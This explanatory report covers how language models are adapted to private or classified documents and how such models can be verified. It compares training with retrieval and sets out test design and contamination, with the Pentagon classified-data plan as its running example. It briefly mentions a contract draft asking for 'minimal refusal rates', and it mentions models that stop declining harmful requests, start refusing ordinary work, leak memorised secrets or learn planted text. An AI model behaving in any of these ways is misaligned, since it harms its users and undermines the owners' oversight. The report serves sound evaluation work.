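# Verifying language models adapted to private document collections

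## Private documents, adapted models and why they are hard to check

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. General models such as those behind ChatGPT learned mostly from public web pages, books and code, so they can answer many questions about published medicine or contract law. They can answer almost none about a particular hospital's dosing procedures, a manufacturer's maintenance records or an intelligence agency's reports, because those documents were never public.

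An organisation that wants a model to work with its private documents can train a general model further on them. Engineers call this domain adaptation. The general model is the base model, and the result is the adapted model. Verifying the adapted model means collecting evidence that it does what its owner thinks it does, and does it well enough for the intended use. Outsiders do much of this work for a general model. Researchers run public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed answers), developers publish safety evaluations, and users complain when something breaks. A model that only a few hundred employees are authorised to use gets very little of this checking.

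### Three ways to bring private documents to a model

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a general model acquires most of what it can do. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, training tries to reduce the quantity

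$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true or where it came from. Learning a wrong figure from an outdated manual reduces the loss just as learning the right one does, and the weights contain no record of which fact came from which document. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. The model learns to answer questions, and to refuse some of them, mainly during this later stage.

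Continued pretraining applies the same next-token procedure to the private documents, raw or rewritten. It exposes the model to the organisation's abbreviations, phrasing and facts. It does not directly train the model to answer questions, so engineers usually follow it with other training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of a question and the answer that the organisation wants. A hospital might pair "How long must a nurse wait before the second dose under procedure 14?" with "Forty minutes". The loss is usually the same sum as before, taken over the tokens of the answer only. A member of staff or another language model has to produce these pairs from the documents, and the model learns to repeat any mistakes in them.

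Both kinds of training can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer, and engineers use it mainly for fine-tuning. Suppose one block of the model's weights is a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the adapted model computes with $W + BA$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 16, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers, while $W$ holds about 16.8 million. The owner can keep the thin matrices in a separate file and remove them, which helps a tester compare the model with and without them. But a small file can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because $BA$ is part of the computation for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the documents.

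Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the documents in a search system, usually cut into passages. When a user asks a question, the system looks for the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model with the question. If procedure 14 changes, the owner replaces one file and the next answer can draw on the new version. The system can also check a user's permissions before it supplies a passage. The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* compares the arrangement to a secure room. It cites Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, on the main attraction for defence agencies, which is that analysts can retrieve only what their job entitles them to see.

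Despite those advantages, one reason to train on secret documents is that retrieval fails when the search fails. A question phrased in ordinary language may not match a report full of code names, and some questions depend on a pattern across thousands of reports, of which the model can read only a handful at once. Training might help with both problems, but it would put the material into the model's weights, which have no access list. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the general problem in The News as a catch-22, in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful. Fortune (2026), in an April report on start-ups that serve US defence agencies, treats their need for secrecy as an extreme case of a dilemma common to anyone who puts confidential data through an off-the-shelf model.

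### Closed-book and open-book tests

A model can get information from its weights or from the text in its prompt, so testers need two kinds of test. In a closed-book test, the model answers without the source document, while in an open-book test it is given the document or the relevant page.

If the adapted model answers the question about the forty-minute rule correctly with the book closed, it may have learned the fact from the private documents, it may have guessed, or forty minutes may be the standard interval in published nursing guides. Running the same question on the base model helps to separate these cases. If the base model also answers "forty minutes", the question does not measure the effect of the private training. If the adapted model fails with the book closed and passes with it open, it can read the procedure but has not reliably learned it, and retrieval is probably the better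 tool for that kind of question. A model can also pass with the book closed and fail with it open, for example when it learned last year's interval, the tester marks against last year's answer, and the page in view gives this year's. Failure on both tests often suggests that the question is badly written.

In an open-book test, the tester gives the model the right page, but a deployed system that uses retrieval has to find that page. Its accuracy in daily use will therefore usually be lower than its open-book score.

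### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right security clearance. Before any such training, the department would measure how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery.

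Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. It also suggests the department may want to do this because a model trained on classified records could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of. Both accounts rely on the same MIT Technology Review report, so the details are best read as an official's description of what the department intends to do.

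The plan would move from retrieval to training. Companies' models were already running on classified networks in March, but as The Decoder explains, they could only read classified data to answer questions and did not learn from it. The proposed trial on unclassified data is sensible. Good results on satellite images would show that the data centre and the training procedure work, but they would be weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of written intelligence reports, some of which contradict each other.

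No public report up to early October 2026 shows that the classified training has begun. The department's announcements concern deployment, which means running a model and requires no change to its weights. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) covers the May agreements under which eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, will put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for cloud systems that hold classified data. Level 7 is reserved for top-secret and other highly sensitive material. Around the start of September, the department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform. Staff may use them for sensitive but unclassified information, at Impact Level 5. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps that information within its own environment and does not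 use it to train its models.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the new models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which is easy to misread as meaning that they were trained on classified data. Tuning could mean anything from new standing instructions to fine-tuning on unclassified forms, and GenAI.mil does not handle classified data. An October summary of the department's AI programme, in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, lists the classified deployments and the additions to GenAI.mil but does not mention training on classified data.

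Still, an absence of reports proves little about a secret programme. The Intercept, a US news site, used a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of the department's contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), later versions of the contracts add new items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out their descriptions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the items include classified training.

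### Who can see the documents, the weights and the tests

People who check an adapted model from outside usually share that ignorance, and insiders have a milder form of it. Public benchmarks help neither group much. A medical benchmark covers published medicine, so an adapted model can match the base model's score even if it has learned none of the hospital's procedures, or has learned the version that the hospital withdrew. Somebody must therefore write a new test from the hospital's documents.

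That person and whoever marks the answers both need permission to read the documents. On a classified network this means a security clearance. In a hospital it means a lawful reason to see patient records, and in a law firm it may mean the client's consent. Usually few people have both the permission and the expertise, and they have other work to do.

Adapted models are also hard to check because one company builds the model and another organisation owns the documents. The developer understands the model and may hold the weights, but if it cannot read the documents, it cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The owner can check answers against the documents, but if the developer hosts the model, the owner sees only its outputs. It then cannot inspect the weights or easily confirm that the model is still the one it tested last month. In the Pentagon plan, the division is between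 those who have security clearance and those who don't. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget reports who would own or inspect the trained copy.

Some vendors propose to close the gap by letting the owner of the documents train and keep the model. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes Missionforce Foundry, a platform from the software company Salesforce that would let an agency train models inside its own classified or air-gapped systems (ones with no connection to outside networks) and keep the weights. These are the vendor's claims, and they do not show that any agency has trained a model on classified data. The arrangement would make internal testing easier, but one organisation would hold the documents, weights, tests and results, so outsiders would have to rely on its account.

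The tests also need protecting. The contracts that The Intercept obtained allow the AI companies to receive sensitive information that could include benchmark datasets for defence uses. A developer can use a benchmark to learn what its customer cares about. But if the questions or answers end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may score well only because it was trained on them.

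| Arrangement | Who can read the documents | Who holds the adapted weights | Who can see private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner trains an open-weight model on its own machines | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Owner uses a developer's hosted training service | Owner; developer's access depends on the contract | Developer | Owner, unless it shares them |
| Pentagon plan of March 2026 | The department; rarely, company staff with clearance | Not public; the copy sits in an accredited data centre | Not public; the 2025 contracts allow some sharing of benchmarks |

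Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better than companies' reports on the risks of their own products. Her argument is strong, because a company with a contract at stake has reasons to judge its own results favourably. But when the documents are secret, an independent assessor needs access, and the organisation under assessment usually decides who gets it.

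Adapted models are also hard to check for a reason unrelated to secrecy. A developer's published safety evaluation describes the model that the developer tested, and further training changes that model's weights. The earlier results still give reason to expect certain behaviour, but they no longer measure it. The customer may also want the behaviour to change. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that OpenAI and the Pentagon call a rejected draft. Customers also switch base models. In September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors', as Vincent reports. LoRA matrices trained for one company's model are useless on another's, so after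 such a move any adaptation and its testing must start again.

### What a verifier has to find out

Most published measurements of adapted models come from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (weights), because researchers can freely train them and inspect their internals. The Pentagon plan concerns large commercial models. Results from small models can suggest what might go wrong in large ones, but they are a poor guide to how often. A verifier has five questions to answer about a model of any size.

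1. Does the model know the documents? It should answer questions about them that the base model cannot, with the book closed if the owner relies on the weights and with the book open if the owner relies on retrieval.
2. Does it invent? An adapted model may have picked up the house style along with the facts, so a made-up procedure can arrive with a convincing reference number. The test has to include questions that the documents do not answer.
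3. Does it still refuse properly? It should decline the harmful requests that the base model declined, and it should not start declining ordinary work.
4. Does it leak? Someone with access to the model may have no right to read everything it trained on, and on a military network that includes colleagues with a lower clearance.
5. Was it trained on what its makers say? The training set may lack documents that the owner believes are in it, or contain withdrawn versions, test questions or text that somebody planted. A good score on the first four questions does not rule any of these out.

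## What training on a document set puts into a model

A hospital's procedure may state the forty-minute rule only once. The model's pretraining data contained the capital of France in thousands of different sentences, which is a large part of why the model can answer questions about France in almost any wording. When engineers adapt a model to private documents, how they handle facts that appear only once largely determines how much the model can recall afterwards.

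### Training on the documents as written

The simplest option is continued pretraining on the raw text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. They tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without access to the documents. It answered 39.49 per cent correctly before the training and fewer afterwards.

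Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow body of text may damage the model's general command of English. Also, a text that states each fact in only one way teaches it in only one direction. This problem is known as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. For example, it might complete "Procedure 14 governs" with "the second dose" but be unable to say which procedure governs the second dose.

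Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, got a small gain from the same kind of training. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on documents about 24 fictitious companies, which could not have appeared in its earlier training data. Closed-book accuracy rose from 6.8 to 13.6 per cent. They ended training when results on a separate set of questions stopped improving, which may explain why accuracy did not fall. The error on those questions fell for about seven passes through the text and then rose sharply.

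The trained model's wrong answers help show what it learned from the documents. When asked who founded one of the companies, it named Emily Carter, a former graphic designer. The founder was Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. The model had learned the founder's first name and what a founder's biography looks like in these documents. A reader without the document would have little reason to doubt the answer.

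### KItCAT: the same text with noise in it

KItCAT tries to prevent this overfitting without producing any new text. On each pass, the software replaces a random share of the tokens that the model reads, but it still trains the model to predict the original ones. If $s_t$ is the original token at position $t$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the damaged text, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_1,\dots,\tilde{s}_{t-1}).$$

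This method differs from ordinary next-token training only in that some of the input tokens are corrupted. The corruption changes on every pass, so the model cannot rely on one exact sequence of words before a fact and has to use the remaining context. Pulivarthi and colleagues tried replacing tokens with random words or a blank "mask" token, and also tried two more elaborate schemes that did worse on average with Mistral. Corrupting 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens worked best.

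The table gives the percentage of correct closed-book answers, as marked by a model grader, for the version with mask tokens.

| Documents | Mistral-7B, untrained | Plain training | KItCAT | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Plain training | KItCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fictitious companies | 6.8 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| IBM manual on storage automation | 25.6 | 29.7 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
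| IBM manual on OpenShift | 11.8 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 18.6 |

With random words instead of masks, Mistral scored even higher on the two manuals, at 43.5 and 20.8. The gains are much smaller on Qwen3-14B, which is larger, newer and from a different developer. We can't tell which of these differences matters, and it would be unwise to expect Mistral's gains from a large commercial model. The absolute scores are also low. On the fictitious companies, KItCAT doubled the result of plain training, but Mistral still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong.

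Pulivarthi and colleagues estimate that KItCAT matched training on ten times as much paraphrased text with about 15 per cent of the computation. It needs no second model to rewrite the documents, so an owner can keep them on a closed network and run the method there with little more than the base model. It works best as a supplement to synthetic text of the kind described next. Synthetic text alone brought accuracy on the companies to 36.1 per cent, and the two methods together brought it to 53.1 per cent.

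### Rewriting the documents

If a model needs repetition in varied wording, another language model can supply it, but plain paraphrase is a weak way to do this. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their articles repeatedly, found that each new batch helped less, and stopped at 38 million tokens.

In EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes them in pairs and threes and, with the document in its prompt, writes a passage about how they are related. For a hospital procedure, one passage might connect the drug to the waiting time, and another might connect the waiting time to the nurse who checks it. This produced 455 million tokens of synthetic text from 1.3 million tokens of source text. After continued pretraining on the synthetic text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.22 per cent of the questions correctly without access to the documents, up from 39.49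 per cent. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

The passages contain no facts that were missing from the documents, so it may seem odd that they help. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which knowledge is a set of links between things. A document that links A to B in one place and B to C in another teaches those two links, and a synthetic passage about A and C spells out the third. The share of links that the model has learned after $t$ rounds of rewriting is then roughly

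$$p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the share that the documents state outright, and $C$ is the further share that a reader could work out by chaining statements. The sum is the part of $C$ that no passage has yet covered. In it, $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links of type $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one round covers such a link. Early text covers the links that are easy to reach, later text adds less and less, and the total never exceeds $p + C$. The curve fits the measured accuracy well up to 455 million tokens. It assumes that the writing model makes no mistakes, but GPT-4 can add a relation that the documents don't support, and the adapted model will learn it. A verifier should therefore sample the synthetic text as well as the originals.

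Rewriting documents as question-answer pairs is more direct, because the model practises the task that users will give it. But the model gets no practice on details that no question covers, such as an exception in paragraph nine. EntiGraph has the same gap for anything that its first step fails to list. Many owners also cannot send confidential documents to GPT-4, so they would have to run an open model on their own machines, as Pulivarthi and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120B in their cost comparison.

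### Distillation from a copy that can see the document

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's next-token probabilities. For private documents, engineers can use two copies of the same model, a teacher with the document in its prompt and a student without it. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the engineers then discard the teacher. The copies start with identical weights, so any difference between their answers comes from the document.

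Engineers have to choose whether the student or the teacher writes the answers on which the two copies are compared. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies probabilities at every token. This has worked well for transferring behaviour because the student practises on the sort of text it will produce. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, found that it works badly for transferring facts and built a small test to find out why.

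Their document was a list of 64 lines of the form "The code for {key} is {code}", with random codes. A student cannot guess the codes without having seen the list, so any it recalls must have come from training. They varied the alphabet from 2 to 62 symbols and the code length from 2 to 128 symbols, and trained Qwen3-1.7B for 400 steps on each combination.

Part of the trouble was the measure of distance between the two copies. Write $T(a)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $a$ and $S(a)$ for the student's. Forward KL is $D(T\|S) = \sum_a T(a)\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}$. It is large when the student neglects a token that the teacher favours. Reverse KL swaps the roles, $D(S\|T) = \sum_a S(a)\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)}$, and is large when the student favours a token that the teacher rejects. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL. If $z_a$ is the student's raw score for token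 $a$, before the software converts scores into probabilities, training changes that score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial D(S\|T)}{\partial z_a} = S(a)\left[\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)} - D(S\|T)\right].$$

The correction is the student's current probability for the token multiplied by a term that measures how far the two copies disagree. When the student gives a token almost no probability, the correction is therefore almost zero, however high the teacher's probability is. A fact that exists only in a private document is made up of such unlikely tokens. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, the teacher gives it 0.99, and the reverse KL is 10. The gradient is then about −0.00002. For forward KL the gradient is $S(a) - T(a)$, or about −0.99, which is some 40,000 times larger.

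The test confirmed this. With the easiest codes, students trained with forward KL stopped improving within 100 steps, while those trained with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. Reverse KL failed more often as the alphabet grew and each symbol became harder to guess, and it made little difference which copy wrote the answers.

After forward KL removed that obstacle, training on the student's own answers still limited recall. If the code is ABCD and the student writes X first, the rest of its answer only trains it on how to continue from X. It learns nothing about what follows A or AB until it gets the first symbol right. Students trained on their own answers therefore learned codes from front to back, and their recall collapsed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while recall stayed near the maximum for students trained on the teacher's answers.

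Adaptive-Policy Distillation, or APD, changes both choices, but only where the copies disagree. At each token it computes a gate

$$g = 1 - e^{-D(T\|S)/\tau},$$

which is near 0 when the copies agree and near 1 when they are far apart; the setting $\tau$ controls how much disagreement it takes. The software draws the next token from a mixture with share $g$ from the teacher and $1-g$ from the student, and it mixes forward and reverse KL in the same proportions. As the student learns the document, the gate closes.

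### How much APD recovers from real documents

Cho and colleagues then used 20 research papers on language processing from the QASPER dataset and 20 biomedical articles from BioASQ. For each document, they trained a separate copy of the model on roughly 600 to 1,300 machine-written questions and tested it on about 100 others that GPT-5.4 wrote. The QASPER score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The BioASQ score is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the model's first answer is right, one half if the second is, and so on.

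| | Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | Qwen3-8B, QASPER | Qwen3-8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, closed-book | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
| Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| APD | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
| Untrained, open-book | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Share of the gap closed by APD | 67% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

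APD scored highest of the eleven methods in all four columns. For Llama on QASPER, having the document in context raised F1 by 0.616, from 0.148 to 0.764, and APD recovered 0.410 of that gain, about two thirds. This was the best of the four results, and in the other three APD recovered about half. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs also scored fairly well, and well above on-policy distillation.

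Most of the benefit came from very few tokens. At a setting where the gate was more than half open on only 3.8 per cent of tokens before training, Llama still reached 0.469 on BioASQ, against 0.486 for the best setting. The student would have written most words in an answer anyway, and the private content is in a few names and numbers. A grader that rewards answers for broadly resembling the right one can therefore fail to show whether the model has learned anything.

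There are several reasons not to expect these scores from a model trained on an organisation's archive. Each copy of the model learned a single document, short enough to fit in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with ten thousand documents in one model. The researchers also kept a test question only if its answer appeared in the article, so the scores give little evidence of whether a model can draw conclusions from information in several places. On the 62 answerable questions that people wrote for QASPER, Llama scored 0.453 with APD and 0.471 with plain fine-tuning, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions.

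Averages also hid some complete failures. A few trained copies gave the same answer to almost every question, including one that gave the same yes-or-no answer to 105 of 106 questions. None of the copies trained with APD at the chosen settings did this, but these failures are a reason to check scores for each document. Every method also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Llama's average over six unrelated benchmarks fell from 0.517 to between 0.381 and 0.444, while Qwen's fell much less.

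### When new facts disturb old ones

Training a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted simple questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question many times with different example prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

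The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it got worse at other questions, in a nearly straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 per cent, and one that has gone on to learn everything about 36.4. Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by filtering out the unknown facts. Neither helps an owner much when the unknown facts are the whole purpose of the training.

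Researchers describe the result as more hallucination, using the word narrowly to mean wrong answers to questions about things the model knew before the training. A model that makes up a procedure when the documents contain none is failing in a different way, which needs a separate test.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, taught a small model (mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B) about some of them, and then fine-tuned it further. When every fine-tuning example of one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had already learned about. Its accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell too. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the fine-tuning data included no already learned facts of the same type.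 Private documents may be close to this worst case, because they contain types of fact, such as an organisation's internal part numbers, for which the base model has learned no examples.

The same experiment covers questions that take several steps, such as whether two people's fields of study belong to the same faculty. Training on new facts through one such task lowered scores on all the others, with a larger drop on plain recall than on most of the reasoning tasks. These drops measure damage to old knowledge. There is much less evidence on whether a model can combine newly learned facts. Yang and colleagues give one encouraging example, in which their adapted model compares two articles by the same author.

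*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a better idea of which old facts are at risk. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters new facts about made-up places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. Names between these extremes caused intermediate losses, and at 10,000 facts accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

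They explain this by treating the model as a store in which similar names sit close together. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the model's score for an old fact by roughly

$$\text{(push towards the new answer)} \times \text{(overlap between the new name and the old one)}.$$

Milan overlaps heavily with Bergadena, so the model's answer for Milan also shifts towards Greece. A random identifier produces an equally strong update but overlaps with almost nothing, so it has little effect on other answers. The account predicts which facts will be most affected, but not by how much. If it holds for organisations' documents, the main concern is private facts that closely resemble public ones, such as a hospital's local version of a national guideline or an internal product named after a commercial one. Testers should also ask the model about the public counterpart.

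Kaplan and colleagues also found a remedy, self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model during later training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. LoRA did far worse, even though it leaves the original weights fixed. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between words, also protected old facts, but the model then learned only about 1 per cent of the new ones. Dang and colleagues found that a simpler measure, finishing the training with a small amount of known material, also helps. These results come mostly from short questions and small models, so a larger model trained on whole documents might lose more or less.

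### Training compared with retrieval

In the QuALITY experiment by Yang and colleagues, retrieval improved accuracy more than training did. The unadapted Llama model with a search system answered 60.35 per cent of questions correctly, against 56.22 per cent for the adapted model without access to the articles. Training gave about 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval did, and using both raised accuracy to 62.60 per cent. Searching was easy, however, because every question named the article and its author, and the results included the right article 99.6 per cent of the time. Staff rarely know which report they want. Training might do better than retrieval where search often misses, but this experiment did not test that. The small model's reading ability also limited the retrieval score, as GPT-4 answered 86.09 per cent of questions correctly when given the article.

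The best argument for training is that it avoids processing the same text repeatedly. If thousands of people ask about the same long manual every day, a system that puts the manual in the prompt must process it each time. Cho and colleagues give this as their reason for moving it into the weights. Training may also teach the model the organisation's vocabulary, which helps it understand the pages that a search finds. The case for training is strongest for material that rarely changes and that every user is allowed to read.

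Retrieval is usually the better choice for material that changes, because the owner only has to replace a file. An adapted model needs another round of training, which carries the risks to older facts described above, and training on the new interval may not remove the old one.

Deleting a document is harder after training than with retrieval, where the owner removes the file, its index entries and any stored copies. The only sure way to delete it from a trained model is to go back to the base model and train again without the document and everything derived from it. That includes any synthetic text, which in EntiGraph is 350 times as long as the originals. Each EntiGraph passage comes from a single document, so the owner can find the passages to remove if they kept a record of which document each came from. With LoRA, removing the added matrices removes what the model learned from every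 document they were trained on. An owner could train separate matrices for each document, but would then still need a good search system to pick the right ones for each question.

Training also loses the permission checks that a search system can make, since an adapted model may reproduce memorised text for anyone who can query it. Separate adapted models for each level of clearance would help, but each would have to be trained and tested. For most organisations, it is probably sensible to train on stable material that all users may see and use retrieval for the rest. Even then, a model can have an old figure in its weights and a new one in a retrieved document. The QuALITY experiment got a good result from combining training with retrieval, but its articles never changed, so it doesn't show which figure the model would give.

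## Building a test from documents the public has never seen

To find out which figure an adapted model will give, a tester has to ask it a question that can be answered only from the private documents. Such questions are harder to write than they sound, because most of what a secret document states may be common knowledge in the trade. A general model can then answer questions about the document without having seen it.

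### Asking the untrained model first

The basic check is to ask the base model every draft question before any training, once without the source page (closed-book) and once with it (open-book). The most useful questions are those it answers correctly only with the page.

The share of questions that models can answer without the source varies widely. In *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, three models from OpenAI and Google tried all 1,604 draft questions without the files and were allowed to decline. The final test leaves out the 190 questions (11.8 per cent) that at least two of the models answered correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports much higher figures for four benchmarks for web-search systems. Without search tools, models answered between 20.4 and 62.0 per cent of the questions correctly within four attempts, with an average of 38.9 per cent across 24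 pairings of a model with a benchmark.

A model that answers correctly without the source may have worked the answer out rather than memorised it. This distinction hardly matters to the owner of private documents, but lucky guesses are a bigger problem. Three models guessing at random on a four-option question will produce two or more right answers about 16 per cent of the time, so this kind of screen discards some good questions unless the models are allowed to decline or have to answer in their own words.

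It is usually better to set aside the questions a model can answer without the source than to delete them. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, keeps them in a separate group for analysis. It first limited them to 25 per cent of the total, then raised the limit to 50 per cent because its panel of models had rated more questions answerable without the source than people did. Another reason for a hospital to keep them is that its staff will also ask the adapted model ordinary nursing questions. A lower score on those after training would suggest that learning new facts had damaged the model's earlier knowledge.

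### Invented facts

A tester who invents a fact can be sure that it is absent from the pretraining data. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events with their own people, places and dates, and write documents about each event in five styles, such as news reports and corporate documents. GPT-4o then wrote questions about the documents and tried to answer each one both "blind", with only the question, and "informed", with the document. The multiple-choice test used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer blind.

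Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents, mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text, and accuracy on the questions rose. In one version of the experiment, they left out every document about a third of the events. Accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training data, even though the models cannot have learned facts from documents they never saw. The researchers conclude that some mixture of facts and general patterns in the fictional text produced the gain, and they suspect that the documents overlapped more than intended. The models may have learned what correct answers in this fictional world tend to sound like.

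A hospital could use the same idea by adding twenty procedures for a ward that doesn't exist to the training data of a test copy. If the copy can state the ward's dosing intervals, it learned them in training. But the *FictionalQA* result means the hospital should also ask about invented procedures that it left out of training, and compare the results. Staff should never use the test copy, because it could present invented procedures as real.

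### Searching public text

Testers can also search for the private documents in the kind of text that general models learn from. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of it, including two open pretraining collections and three crawls of the web from early 2025. They used it to look for the questions of well-known benchmarks. For each question, the software takes every 50-character string that starts at a word and calculates

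$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of these strings that occur in the collection}}{\text{number of strings in the question}}.$$

They call a question clean if $\eta$ is below 20 per cent and dirty if it is 80 per cent or more. In the DCLM-baseline collection, 27.7 per cent of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty. The correct answer appeared there with 82.6 per cent of all dirty items.

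The owner of private documents can run the same search on passages from the documents themselves. A match may show that a supposedly confidential procedure was copied from a published national guideline, or that somebody has leaked it. The search should run on the owner's machines, since typing secret sentences into a public search page would disclose them. A large organisation can do this because the whole index takes up about 20 terabytes.

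A search without matches is weaker evidence. The software finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses reworded versions of the rule. Developers of commercial models also rarely publish their training data, which may include text that no open collection holds. The closed-book test of the base model partly makes up for this, because a model that learned the rule from a paraphrase may still answer the question.

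### A closed catalogue of 8,283 company tools

Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues at the software company SAP (2026) tested a kind of private knowledge that is easier to isolate. Their paper, *ToolSense*, studies models that learn a catalogue of software tools, each with a name and a description. Each tool gets a new token, and a first stage of training teaches the model to connect that token with the tool's description. Most of the experiments use a public catalogue of about 47,000 tools, whose documentation the base models may have already seen.

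To rule that out, they repeated the first stage with a company catalogue of 8,283 tools that had never appeared in a public collection, 918 for human resources and 7,365 for finance. They trained Gemma3-4B with LoRA. The questions referred to each tool only by its token, so the model had to recall what the tool did.

| | Human resources | Finance | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | 50% (300 questions) | 52% (400 questions) | 25% |
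| Yes-or-no questions | 67% (200 questions) | 80% (400 questions) | 50% |

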